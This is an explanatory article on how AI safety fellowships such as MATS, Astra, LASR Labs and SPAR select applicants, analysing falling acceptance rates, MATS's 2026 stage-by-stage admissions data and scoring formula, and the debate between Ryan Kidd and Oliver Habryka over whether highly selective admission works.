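# Competitive selection and credential signaling in AI safety fellowship admissions

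## How AI safety fellowships choose people, and how acceptance rates fell

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term research placement, usually paid, in which a newcomer works on a project under an experienced mentor. AI safety studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its fellowships cover policy as well as technical work on AI models, and most last three to six months. People apply partly because AI companies, nonprofit research groups and government institutes hire many former fellows. Far more people apply than the programs can take. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, puts the number of rejections per program in the hundreds and sometimes thousands.

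### The programs and what they ask of applicants

The largest full-time program is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that works mainly from Berkeley and London. For summer 2026 it planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors, including mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The program is divided into streams, each with a research agenda, a group of fellows, and one mentor or a team of mentors. Streams are grouped into tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical or Theory. Each stream ranks its own applicants, and one of them, the "megastream", pools mentors from several organizations behind a single application. After the first 10 to 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, so initial admission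 is the more selective step.

Two AI companies have their own programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It reported in its latest call for applications that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Applicants need no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, scheduled for September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, handles applications and interviews for Anthropic and also runs the Astra Fellowship. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes the technical half of that fellowship.

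LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper under a supervisor. Pivotal is smaller than MATS, with 129 alumni over seven cohorts. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, differs most from the rest because it is remote, takes 5 to 20 hours a week, and admits both undergraduates and working professionals.

| Program | Length and place | Pay | Steps in selection |
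|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, mainly Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | General form with reasoning test; assessments for the Empirical track; mentor review, often with interviews and work tests |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 cohorts | 4 months, Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 a week | Application and reference check; technical assessments and interviews; research discussion |
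| Astra (Constellation), from September 2026 | 5 months, mainly Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Screening; coding test and referral check; work tests; interview |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 in total | Skills assessment; interview |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months part-time, remote | None | Mentors choose from general and project-specific answers |

Anthropic's weekly stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, twice Astra's. On top of stipends, Anthropic and Constellation each budget about $15,000 a month per fellow for computing, and MATS budgets up to $16,000 on its technical tracks.

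Coding screens and work tests recur in these procedures. A coding screen is a timed programming test that software scores automatically, so programs can use it to cut a large pool with little staff time. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS decided to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering ability, and for several cohorts it used CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform. An applicant commenting under Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in 2026 mentioned a CodeSignal round there as well. A work test is a task that resembles the job, such as a take-home exercise in research engineering. It takes applicants hours to complete and usually takes a mentor some time to read, so programs tend to use it after they have narrowed the pool.

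Under the procedure MATS set out for winter 2027, all applicants fill in a general form with two long answers of 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees, and a 20-minute reasoning test on numerical, probabilistic and spatial problems. Applicants to the Empirical track who pass this stage take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment, which MATS also calls a work test, takes three to five hours. These applicants then choose streams, while applicants to the other six tracks choose streams directly. Mentors review the applications they receive, often with interviews and further work tests, and a matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

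Many applicants see the programs as a ladder. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges the programs on a grid by track and readiness. For technical research, it puts MATS, Astra and the two company fellowships at the top stage, and SPAR, LASR Labs and Pivotal one stage below. Its author admits that the placements are partly guesswork, and one commenter thought it "wild" to put SPAR level with ERA, which the commenter saw as full-time, paid and competitive. The disagreement matters when comparing acceptance rates, because a part-time remote program and a full-time one in Berkeley draw somewhat different pools of applicants.

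### MATS admissions in summer 2026, stage by stage

The most detailed account of how a fellowship selects its applicants is MATS (2026), an analysis of application data from five cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. It focuses mainly on the summer 2026 cohort. Previously, each stream reviewed its own applicants, but in 2026 MATS reviewed everyone centrally first and passed a smaller pool to the streams. The counts below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

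| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first step was light. MATS had shortened the form that year and told applicants to expect one to two hours' work. They described their background and motivation and ticked the tracks that interested them. A large language model then screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum bar, and that removed only 212. (MATS meanwhile forbade applicants to use a language model for any part of their own writing unless a form or test expressly allowed it.)

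At the second stage a language model graded each applicant's materials against rubrics, and for the Empirical track MATS combined the grades into a composite score, a weighted sum:

Composite = 0.50 × Research Skills + 0.35 × Technical Execution + 0.15 × Soft Skills

Technical Execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Multiplying the weights gives machine-learning engineering 17.5% of the composite and mathematics 7%. MATS also multiplied the Research Skills grade by 1.0 if the person's experience directly matched the streams in question, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. The grade therefore has a weight of 0.50 for someone with directly relevant experience and 0.30 for someone from a distant field. That difference is more than the entire weight of soft skills.

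This stage removed 1,187 people, about 60% of those who had passed the first screen and more than any other step. According to MATS's description of the process, roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score advance, but 804 did. Part of the gap must come from applicants below the composite bar, for whom MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three special routes. The Empirical track alone accounts for 638 of the 804.

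The streams then invited 519 people to a work test or an interview and ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waitlist. People in the field call waitlisted applicants, and others who fell just short, near misses. The machine-graded score removed more applicants than the streams did, but the streams were stricter, ranking only 23.5% of the people who reached them. An applicant's chance of an offer was about one in 17 at the start, one in four after an invitation, and two in three after a ranking.

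Offer rates also differed by track. Among people who ticked Empirical, 107 of 1,683 received an offer, or 6.4%, compared with 5.4% for Technical Governance, 5.2% for Theory, 3.8% for Policy & Strategy and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure. In MATS's table, Theory did better than Empirical only at the step from reaching the streams to getting a ranking, and Compute Infrastructure did not do better at any step, although MATS's written summary says both did better at most stages. The track figures need some caution because people could tick several tracks, and one offer counts under each of them. The five tracks' offers add up to 186, but only 126 offers were made.

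MATS let people apply to as many streams as they wanted, and those who applied to more were more likely to get a ranking. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams got a ranking, compared with 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a number separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who got a ranking has a higher number than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC for the number of streams was 0.63. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. The number of streams and the composite score had a correlation of 0.43, so people with high scores tended to apply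 to more streams.

MATS concluded from that correlation that applying widely does little in itself, and that strong candidates simply apply to more streams. Its regression does not support this conclusion well enough. When the model included both the number of streams and the composite score on a common scale, their coefficients were 0.28 and 0.19, respectively. Among people with similar scores, those who applied to more streams still tended to be more successful, and the number of streams was a stronger predictor than the score. This does not prove that an extra application helps, since people with many relevant interests may differ in ways that no rubric captured, but it also does not justify telling applicants that applying widely does little.

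This part of the analysis covers 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream, but the stage table shows only 804 reaching the streams. MATS does not explain the difference. The rankings in both add up to the same 189 people, so the counts differ only in who is treated as having entered the third stage, which does not affect the overall 5.7%.

### Acceptance rates since 2022

An acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applicants, and the main difficulty is deciding who counts as an applicant. A program with several stages can count everyone who submitted the first form or only those who completed every stage, and MATS has reported rates using both counts.

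| MATS cohort | Acceptance rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | Applicants to the first open round |
| Summer 2023 | 15% | 69 acceptances from 461 applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants |
| Summer 2025 | about 7% | Applicants who completed all stages |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 first-stage applicants |

The 15% acceptance rate for 2023 is for entry to an initial training phase. Sixty of the 69 people admitted, or 13% of all applicants, went on to the research phase. Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors, from 0% to 31%, and one mentor rejected every applicant because no application met the standard.

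Acceptance rates have clearly fallen over the long term, but nearly all of the decline came before 2026. The 2026 rate is higher than the previous year's 4.3% for first-stage applicants, but lower than the 7% figure. The 4.3% is the better comparison because the 2026 count of 2,203 people also includes everyone who submitted the first form.

Both acceptance rates for summer 2025 are based on the same acceptances, so about six in ten first-stage applicants must have completed every stage. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for that cohort. If the 7% rate is based on those applications, MATS accepted about 100 people, and some 2,400 had started. By that estimate, the summer 2026 pool was no larger, but MATS had shortened the form and more people finished it. The rise in completed applications from 1,454 to 2,210 may therefore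 be due in large part to the shorter form rather than greater interest, though this inference relies on rounded figures.

Few other programs publish a rate. Pivotal reported a rate of roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post meant to stop good candidates from giving up too soon. In a 2026 call for applications, it gave its usual rate as about 3% and the range for similar programs as 1% to 5%. Anthropic and Constellation don't state a rate in their calls. SPAR's rates are much higher and rise with the number of projects a person applies to. *Advice for applying*, published by SPAR, reports that in fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

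### Why a falling rate need not mean a lower chance of entry

SPAR's figures count people. Most programs' rates count applications to one program, and those can fall without anyone's prospects getting worse. Suppose that 1,000 people want a fellowship and that five programs have 60 places each, 300 in all. If each person applies to one program and they spread out evenly, every program receives 200 applications for 60 places and accepts 30%. Now let all 1,000 apply to all five. Every program receives 1,000 applications for the same 60 places and accepts 6%. Nobody can take two places, so once people with several offers have chosen and the programs have worked down their waitlists, 300 people still get in. The chance of ending up somewhere is 30% either way. (The 6% counts filled places. Some people would turn down duplicate offers, so each program would make more than 60, and its rate of offers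 would come out a little higher.)

When programs fill all their places, the average program's acceptance rate equals a person's chance of getting in anywhere divided by the number of programs each person applies to. Growth in the number of people applying lowers that chance. If 2,000 people apply to all five programs, each program accepts 3% and each person has a 15% chance of getting in somewhere. If the published rate fell tenfold, from 30% to 3%, only a factor of two would come from more people applying. The remaining factor of five would come from each person applying to more programs.

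Extra applications do create more work for the programs. Five programs that receive 1,000 applications each have 5,000 to read between them instead of 1,000, which gives them more reason to let software do the first reading. The 300 people who get in may also be different. A strong candidate who can apply to only one program may lose out by picking the wrong one, but when everyone applies to five, the candidates whom every program likes are nearly sure of a place somewhere.

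The same arithmetic applies within a single program. In summer 2026, 1,059 people applied to streams at MATS. Based on the averages in MATS's table, they submitted about 8,900 stream applications, or more than eight each. The 126 offers amount to 1.4% of stream applications but almost 12% of these applicants.

SPAR's three rates give some idea of how much an extra application helps. People who sent one or two applications had a 13% chance of a place, or roughly 9% per application. If further applications were independent draws at those odds, eight would bring the chance to about 52%, but the actual figure for six to ten was 33%. One likely reason is that mentors look for similar things, so someone rejected by one mentor is more likely to be rejected by the next. Another is that people who apply to a single project may have picked it because it fits them unusually well. Competition was also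 very uneven, with 249 applications for the most popular project in that round and five for the least popular.

Low acceptance rates do little to discourage people who have little to lose by applying. A calculator in Pivotal's post gives the example of an imaginary undergraduate who estimates a 2% chance of acceptance. The fellowship pays £7,500, the student values its other benefits at £8,000, and taking it means giving up £3,000 of part-time earnings. A place is therefore worth £12,500, and a 2% chance of one is worth £250. The application takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour, or £80 in total, and what the student learns by applying is valued at £10. The expected net gain is £180, and applying would still be worthwhile at a 0.6% chance. An imaginary professional who would give up £16,000 of salary and values time at £60 an hour would expect a small loss even at a 10% chance. Low rates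 may therefore first deter the people with the best alternatives rather than the weakest candidates.

A commenter on the post, who had been submitting as many applications as they had energy for, objected that submitting one application often means giving up another elsewhere. The commenter also suspected that a minority of applicants have good odds and the majority have almost no chance. MATS's stage counts are consistent with this, though they cannot show how much applicants could have known about their odds beforehand.

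Determining how far chances have really fallen would require a count of distinct people across all the programs, which the programs' published figures don't include. Applying to several programs is common enough that Pivotal warns users of its calculator that a person who gets into ten fellowships can accept only one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions that a shared database of applicants is in preparation, which will make the count possible if the programs use it.

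### Applicants, mentors and places

Places have also grown, but more slowly than applications. MATS's last five cohorts up to summer 2026 received 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications. Summer cohorts draw more applicants than winter ones, so it is fairer to compare summers, and the summer figure rose by 87% from 2024 to 2026. From summer 2023 to summer 2026, applicants increased almost fivefold, from 461 to 2,210, while fellows doubled from 60 to 120.

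Over those same three years, the number of mentors rose from 15 to 100. This was faster than the growth in applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that places are scarce because mentors are. The number of fellows per mentor fell from four to 1.2, though part of that fall reflects how mentors are counted, since the megastream lists many who supervise projects jointly. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting everyone who applied in summer 2022 but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Evidently, more researchers were willing to supervise than MATS chose to use, perhaps because it doubted their fit or could not pay for the fellows they would have taken on.

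Other programs have added places quickly. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that fall, when it expected to take over 200 people, and more than 130 in spring 2026. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In a reply under the calculator post, a defender of the tool cited Pivotal's growth as an example of a wider pattern, guessing that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed largely constant for about two years because capacity kept pace with interest. MATS's acceptance rate fits this guess only for the most recent year. It fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 on either way of counting.

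MATS is also adding places. In autumn 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three, which means 50% more places a year if cohort size stays the same. Rejected applicants can now try again every few months, and people who applied earlier in 2026 could sign in to have the winter 2027 form filled in for them. Some of them will apply three times a year instead of twice, so MATS's published acceptance rate can keep falling even as it admits more people.

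## The case for choosing a few people from many

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, has defended highly selective admissions in interviews and forum discussions. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that MATS picks "the best people" rather than those for whom it could make "the largest delta", or change in what they go on to do. By that standard, a brilliant engineer who would have entered the field anyway can be a better choice than a promising student who would not have entered it without MATS. Kidd wants fellows who will soon lead research and supervise others, because they then create places for more people.

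His argument has six premises, most of them claims of fact that evidence could overturn:

1. Good mentors are scarcer than good applicants. (Fact)
2. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors will only take very strong people. (Fact)
3. A small number of people produce much of the research and many of the organizations that matter. (Fact)
4. Mentors and admissions staff can recognize those people beforehand. (Fact)
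5. Very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so results are worth more the sooner they come. (Forecast)
6. A fellowship should speed up strong people rather than try to convert doubtful ones. (Aim)

If all six hold, MATS should give its places to the applicants whom mentors rank highest, even if it turns away hundreds of capable people.

### Are mentors the limit?

Kidd calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. MATS chooses its mentors with help from about 30 expert advisers. It does not pay the mentors, and Kidd regards them, rather than the fellows, as its main clients. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described selection as "something like a service to mentors". MATS cannot make a mentor take a fellow, and Kidd expects that pushing weaker fellows on the best mentors would waste the mentors'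 time and lose MATS their goodwill.

Kidd's own figures, like the growth in MATS's mentor numbers, suggest that the shortage is narrower than that. He told Into AI Safety that 275 people applied to be mentors for one summer program and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. He estimated that 100 to 150 of the unused mentors were above his bar for excellence, and he passes their names to other programs. In the forum post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold. In the January interview he gave lower figures, about 1.5-fold for mentors and between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold for fellows. By either set of figures, mentor applications are keeping pace with fellow applications, or nearly so.

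Kidd could reply that top mentors are scarce, and that a hundred good mentors do not replace ten outstanding ones. That may be right, but it supports strict selection only for the outstanding mentors' streams. For the others, the limit is partly money. When raising funds for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Giving one fellow to each of 100 to 150 unused mentors would cost about $4 million to $6 million per cohort. That is a lot for MATS to raise three times a year, but the field's funders have made larger commitments. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, announced $50 million for two years from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

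Employers' capacity to hire may be a tighter limit than the supply of mentors. Kidd said in the January interview that fast-growing safety teams have money and open roles but ask whether each new hire is good enough to justify the extra management. He believed that one manager at Anthropic had 18 direct reports. He estimated that the number of people working in AI safety grows by about 25% a year. If applications grow 1.8-fold a year, the number of applicants per working researcher doubles in just under two years. Admitting more beginners would then mostly increase the number of people competing for jobs, unless some of them became managers or founded organizations. This is a better argument for strict selection than the shortage of mentors, because it does not depend on how many people volunteer to supervise.

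### Why a short horizon favors strong applicants

Kidd's preference for speeding people up depends heavily on how much time is left before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). In January 2026, his central estimate for its arrival was 2033, with a 20% chance of it by 2028. MATS reasoned similarly in 2023, when it was trying to grow the field as fast as the supply of mentors and talent prudently allowed. It thought slower, more careful work would suit a world with more time.

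Which applicant to admit depends partly on how long safety research will matter. Suppose a fellowship can admit either a strong researcher, who would then start full-time work six months earlier, or someone who would otherwise never enter the field and would have a one-in-five chance of doing so after the program. Admitting the strong researcher gains the field half a year of that person's output. If safety research will matter for ten more years, admitting the other applicant gains an expected two years of output, so the strong researcher would have to be more than four times as productive to be the better choice. If it will matter for only two and a half years, the expected gain is half a year, and the strong researcher is the better choice if even slightly more productive.

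The calculation assumes that a convert starts producing at once. Programs used to doubt this, which gave them another reason to prefer people who were nearly ready. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and leave degrees or jobs sooner. For SPAR, "most promising" means roughly the top tenth of participants, so the estimate is weak evidence about doubtful applicants in general. But it weakens the case for rejecting talented beginners on the grounds that they take too long to have an impact.

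### How much selection can gain

Even if a few people matter far more than the rest, hard selection only helps if a program can identify them. Personnel researchers measure this by predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and later performance. The standard formula for the benefit is:

Expected gain = predictive validity × mean standardized score of those admitted

A standardized score is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below the average applicant. (A standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The gain is the expected performance of the people admitted minus that of the average applicant, also in standard deviations.

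The mean score of those admitted depends on the acceptance rate. If scores follow a bell curve and a program admits strictly from the top, the mean equals the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share admitted. At MATS's 2022 acceptance rate of 33%, the cutoff is 0.44 standard deviations above the average, the curve's height there is 0.362, and the mean score is 0.362 / 0.33, or 1.10. At its 2026 rate of 5.7%, the cutoff is 1.58, the height is 0.114, and the mean score is 2.01. Multiplying these means by a validity of 0.3 gives gains of 0.33 and 0.60.

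| Acceptance rate | Validity 0 | Validity 0.1 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 5.7% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

A gain of 0.60 means that the average person admitted would outperform about 73% of all applicants, compared with 63% for a gain of 0.33. With only 120 places, that benefit may matter a good deal. But making admission almost six times as strict does not quite double the gain. A program that kept its acceptance rate at 33% and raised its validity from 0.3 to 0.55 would achieve the same gain. As validity nears zero, the gain disappears at every acceptance rate, so even a program that rejects 99% of applicants does no better than a lottery.

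The formula describes averages, but Kidd cares most about exceptional people. The same assumptions can be used to estimate how many of them selection would admit. Among 2,203 applicants, 22 would be in the top 1% for later performance. Admitting 126 people with a validity of 0.3 would include four or five of those 22, compared with one in a lottery. Selection would therefore admit more than three times as many exceptional people as chance but still reject about four in five of them. Both supporters and critics of hard selection can cite this result. It also shows why Kidd's case depends more on high validity than on a low acceptance rate.

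The gain is also relative to the applicant pool, so a falling acceptance rate is poor evidence that fellows are getting better. If 1,000 applicants with no chance of admission joined a pool of 1,000, the acceptance rate would halve and the calculated gain would rise, but the same people would get in. Similarly, Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and found that many of the additional ones were weaker, although the number of strong ones also rose.

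### Have MATS fellows become stronger?

In a discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. When a critic replied that the median participant had clearly got worse, Kidd answered that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores, had "consistently increased", though he said he had no plots prepared.

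MATS has since published the mentor ratings for four cohorts. The table in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) lists each fellow's average rating out of 10 across four categories: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
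| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 | 8.12 | 22% |
| Winter 2025 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 | 7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 | 8.25 | 40% |

The means stay between 7.2 and 7.5 and do not rise steadily. Kidd made his claim before the winter 2026 program began, when the latest three means were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. Those figures support neither him nor the critic. He may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, and the table leaves out 2022 and 2023, when acceptance rates fell sharply.

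The winter 2026 cohort did better than the previous one. In its written summary, MATS reports no clear jump and puts the share of fellows rated 8 or above at around 25% to 35%, but the table shows 40% for winter 2026. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the 0.36-point rise over the previous cohort is larger than chance would usually produce, although ratings of fellows who share a mentor are not fully independent. The 22% for summer 2024 also looks wrong. If the upper quartile was 8.12, at least a quarter of the fellows scored 8 or more, so the long-run improvement is smaller than the last column suggests.

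The lower quartile, the rating that three quarters of fellows reach or exceed, did rise each time, from 6.38 to 6.75 overall. This fits the recollection of someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts and thought the later one had fewer standouts but also fewer very weak fellows. Perhaps MATS has become better at keeping out poor matches than at finding exceptional people, though with about 90 ratings per cohort, the evidence is only suggestive.

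Kidd could defend his claim in several ways:

- Mentors may grade against rising expectations. If fellows in 2026 do more in ten weeks than fellows did in 2024, partly because AI now writes much of their code, a mentor may give the same 7 for better work.
- The people giving the ratings have changed, and so have the forms they fill in. Kidd agreed with the critic that more mentors now care mainly about carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and less about strategic knowledge of AI safety. He considers this a good thing.
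- MATS argues that holding quality steady while cohorts grow is an improvement in itself. The table gives this little support, since it covers 95 fellows in the first cohort and 93 in the last, though some fellows may have no rating.

The first of these would make the ratings useless for comparing cohorts, so they could not support Kidd's original claim either. Kidd himself has described a better method, in which expert advisers compare research papers in pairs and their choices are combined into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. If the advisers judged papers from several cohorts without knowing the year, rising expectations would not distort the ranking. MATS had not yet built such a system when Kidd spoke to Into AI Safety.

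Selectivity hardly changed over this period, so flat ratings do not refute the case for hard selection. In every cohort, the number of fellows with ratings was 7% to 9% of the number of completed applications. At a validity of 0.3, the formula implies a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations between the strictest and least strict years, which is far too small to show up in a table like this one.

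MATS instead concluded that the applicant pool, rather than the scoring rubric, probably limits quality, and that changing the selection process alone will not change the ratings much. That is plausible, but ratings would also stay flat if every version of the process predicted performance about equally poorly, and the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. MATS should spend additional money on recruiting stronger applicants if the pool is the problem, and on better tests if the process is.

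### What SPAR's larger intake shows

In the same discussion, Kidd compared MATS with SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He said SPAR's format was easier to scale. He would bet that the average SPAR participant had much less research impact than the average MATS fellow, though he acknowledged that other differences could explain a gap. The critic readily accepted the bet's premise but replied that nobody was proposing that MATS admit everyone.

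Kidd would probably win, but the result would be weak evidence about selection, because MATS fellows should produce more even if the two programs admitted identical people. A MATS fellow puts in about 480 hours over the main program, and a SPAR participant about 65 to 260. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and lets them give as little as two hours a week.

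Total impact and cost also matter, as well as the average impact per participant. With three times as many participants, SPAR would match MATS's total impact if its average were a third as high, and for much less money. In autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow a stipend and computing budget worth about $30,000 in total for ten weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. Kairos does not publish a cost per participant for SPAR, but calls the marginal cost low, and it had only three staff members in January 2026. The cost gap will probably narrow, because Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR and spend more on things such as computing.

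Kairos counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, and believes that its programs were the main route into the field for a large fraction of them. Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organization or team in the field. These figures are hard to compare because Kairos gives a count without a total number of participants, covers several programs and uses a stricter definition of a relevant job. Sam Holton, discussing MATS and AI Safety Camp, another low-cost program, argued that dividing each program's budget by the number of researchers it produces does not show which deserves the money, because people often move from one program to the next, which makes a cheap early program and an expensive later one complements. A funder has to decide how much to spend on bringing people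 into the field and how much on speeding up those already on their way.

Kairos also assumes that a few people account for most of the value, and it concentrates on the top tenth or so of SPAR's participants. But it identifies many of them after admission, when it has seen them work. SPAR is also selective at admission. If each of its 6,000 applications came from a different person, its 500 places would mean an acceptance rate of about 8%.

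The formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of choosing later. Admitting 5.7% of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.3 produces a group 0.60 standard deviations above the average applicant. Suppose a program instead admitted 33% on the same test, watched them work for three months, and then gave its full support to the best sixth, which is about the same number of people. If we assume that three months of observed work has a validity of 0.5, the final group would be about 1.0 standard deviations above the average applicant. This would require nearly six times as many places in the first round, each with a mentor. The program could not ask that much of Kidd's most sought-after mentors, but it could recruit from the larger group that SPAR uses, which includes former MATS fellows.

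## The case that competition favors polish and familiar backgrounds

The estimates above assume that a test's predictive validity stays the same as the number of applicants grows. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thinks competition itself makes tests less informative. He was the critic who told Kidd in November 2025 that the median MATS participant had got worse. Christopher Clay separately objected in 2025 that nearly all the programs look for researchers, so they pass over people who would be better at running organizations or making policy.

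The two objections are in tension. Habryka wants people who understand and worry about catastrophic risk, whereas many career changers complain that the field already gives too much weight to signs that an applicant belongs.

### How competition can spoil a test

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that fast growth need not dilute the field, because grantmakers and programs such as MATS could enforce high standards even if outreach brought in many weak candidates. Habryka replied that people who think they deserve a place will work against the filter, which makes almost every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, he said, they organize to weaken the field's judgment so that they can get in. He cited elite universities, where he thinks a larger membership has pushed for easier admission and higher grades.

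Kidd answered that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, though he conceded that it might come with time. He also cited the falling acceptance rate. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a program can raise its cutoff while the scores above it become less informative. Habryka said he would expect a falling rate if competition was growing.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A simple model shows how this could happen in admissions. Suppose that an applicant's score is the sum of research ability and preparation, where preparation means anything that raises the score without improving the person's research, such as memorizing typical test problems. If the two are independent, then:

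Validity = 1 / √(1 + r²)

Here r is the spread of preparation among applicants divided by the spread of ability. If everyone gains the same number of points from preparing, r does not change and the same people get in, so the only loss is the time spent preparing. Uneven preparation makes selection less accurate. When r is 0.5, validity is 0.89, and a program that admits 33% of applicants gets people whose ability is on average 0.98 standard deviations above the pool's. When r is 2, validity is 0.45, and a program that admits only 5.7% gets people who are on average 0.90 above, slightly weaker than those in the less selective program.

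Real tests have much lower validity than 0.89, but the same trade-off applies. A program that cuts its admission rate from 33% to 5.7% gains nothing if the validity of its selection process falls from 0.3 to about 0.16.

Some preparation also makes people better at the job. An applicant who practices designing experiments to impress a mentor will probably get better at it. Habryka's objection is therefore strongest against tests that look little like research. If he is right, the same test will forecast mentor evaluations less accurately in later, more competitive cohorts, and people who retake it will gain points without doing better research. Kidd cited rising test scores as evidence of improvement, but scores would also rise if Habryka were right.

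Habryka also compared program applications to what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average car for sale gets worse. In admissions, strong researchers might stop applying if weaker people could produce applications that looked just as good.

### Machine-learning skill, judgment and concern about risk

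Habryka claims more specifically that selection at MATS has drifted toward skill at doing machine-learning research. The organizations that hire for this skill have the most money, and their jobs attract the most applicants. A program that measures its success by job placements will then tend to produce what he called "line-worker talent" rather than people who could lead organizations. He also said that by the end of a MATS program, half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk to humanity.

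Kidd thought from his own experience that Habryka's "half" was wrong, but he would bet that the average fellow now spends far more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. He approved of the change. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows took much interest. The person who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly agreed with Habryka. This person had met some people in the eighth who had no particular concern about existential risk, but thought most fellows were very concerned. A poll found that a significant minority had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the danger. Habryka was probably right about the direction of the change, but nobody produced evidence for his figure.

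The drift could also have happened without gaming. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that most of these people had already been through the program by the time it grew. The mentors also changed, and if new mentors want different skills, MATS can admit different people even if its tests work as well as before. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, who both had other support, and that MATS had decided with a committee that included experts in their field.

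Kidd's main defense was that mentors know what they need. He said that most of the technical mentors Habryka respected cared chiefly about research ability and thought people could learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people can often learn strategy that way, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who did not already care deeply about the risk. He added that mentors who do good research do not necessarily know what matters most for the field. Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more again as AI takes over running experiments.

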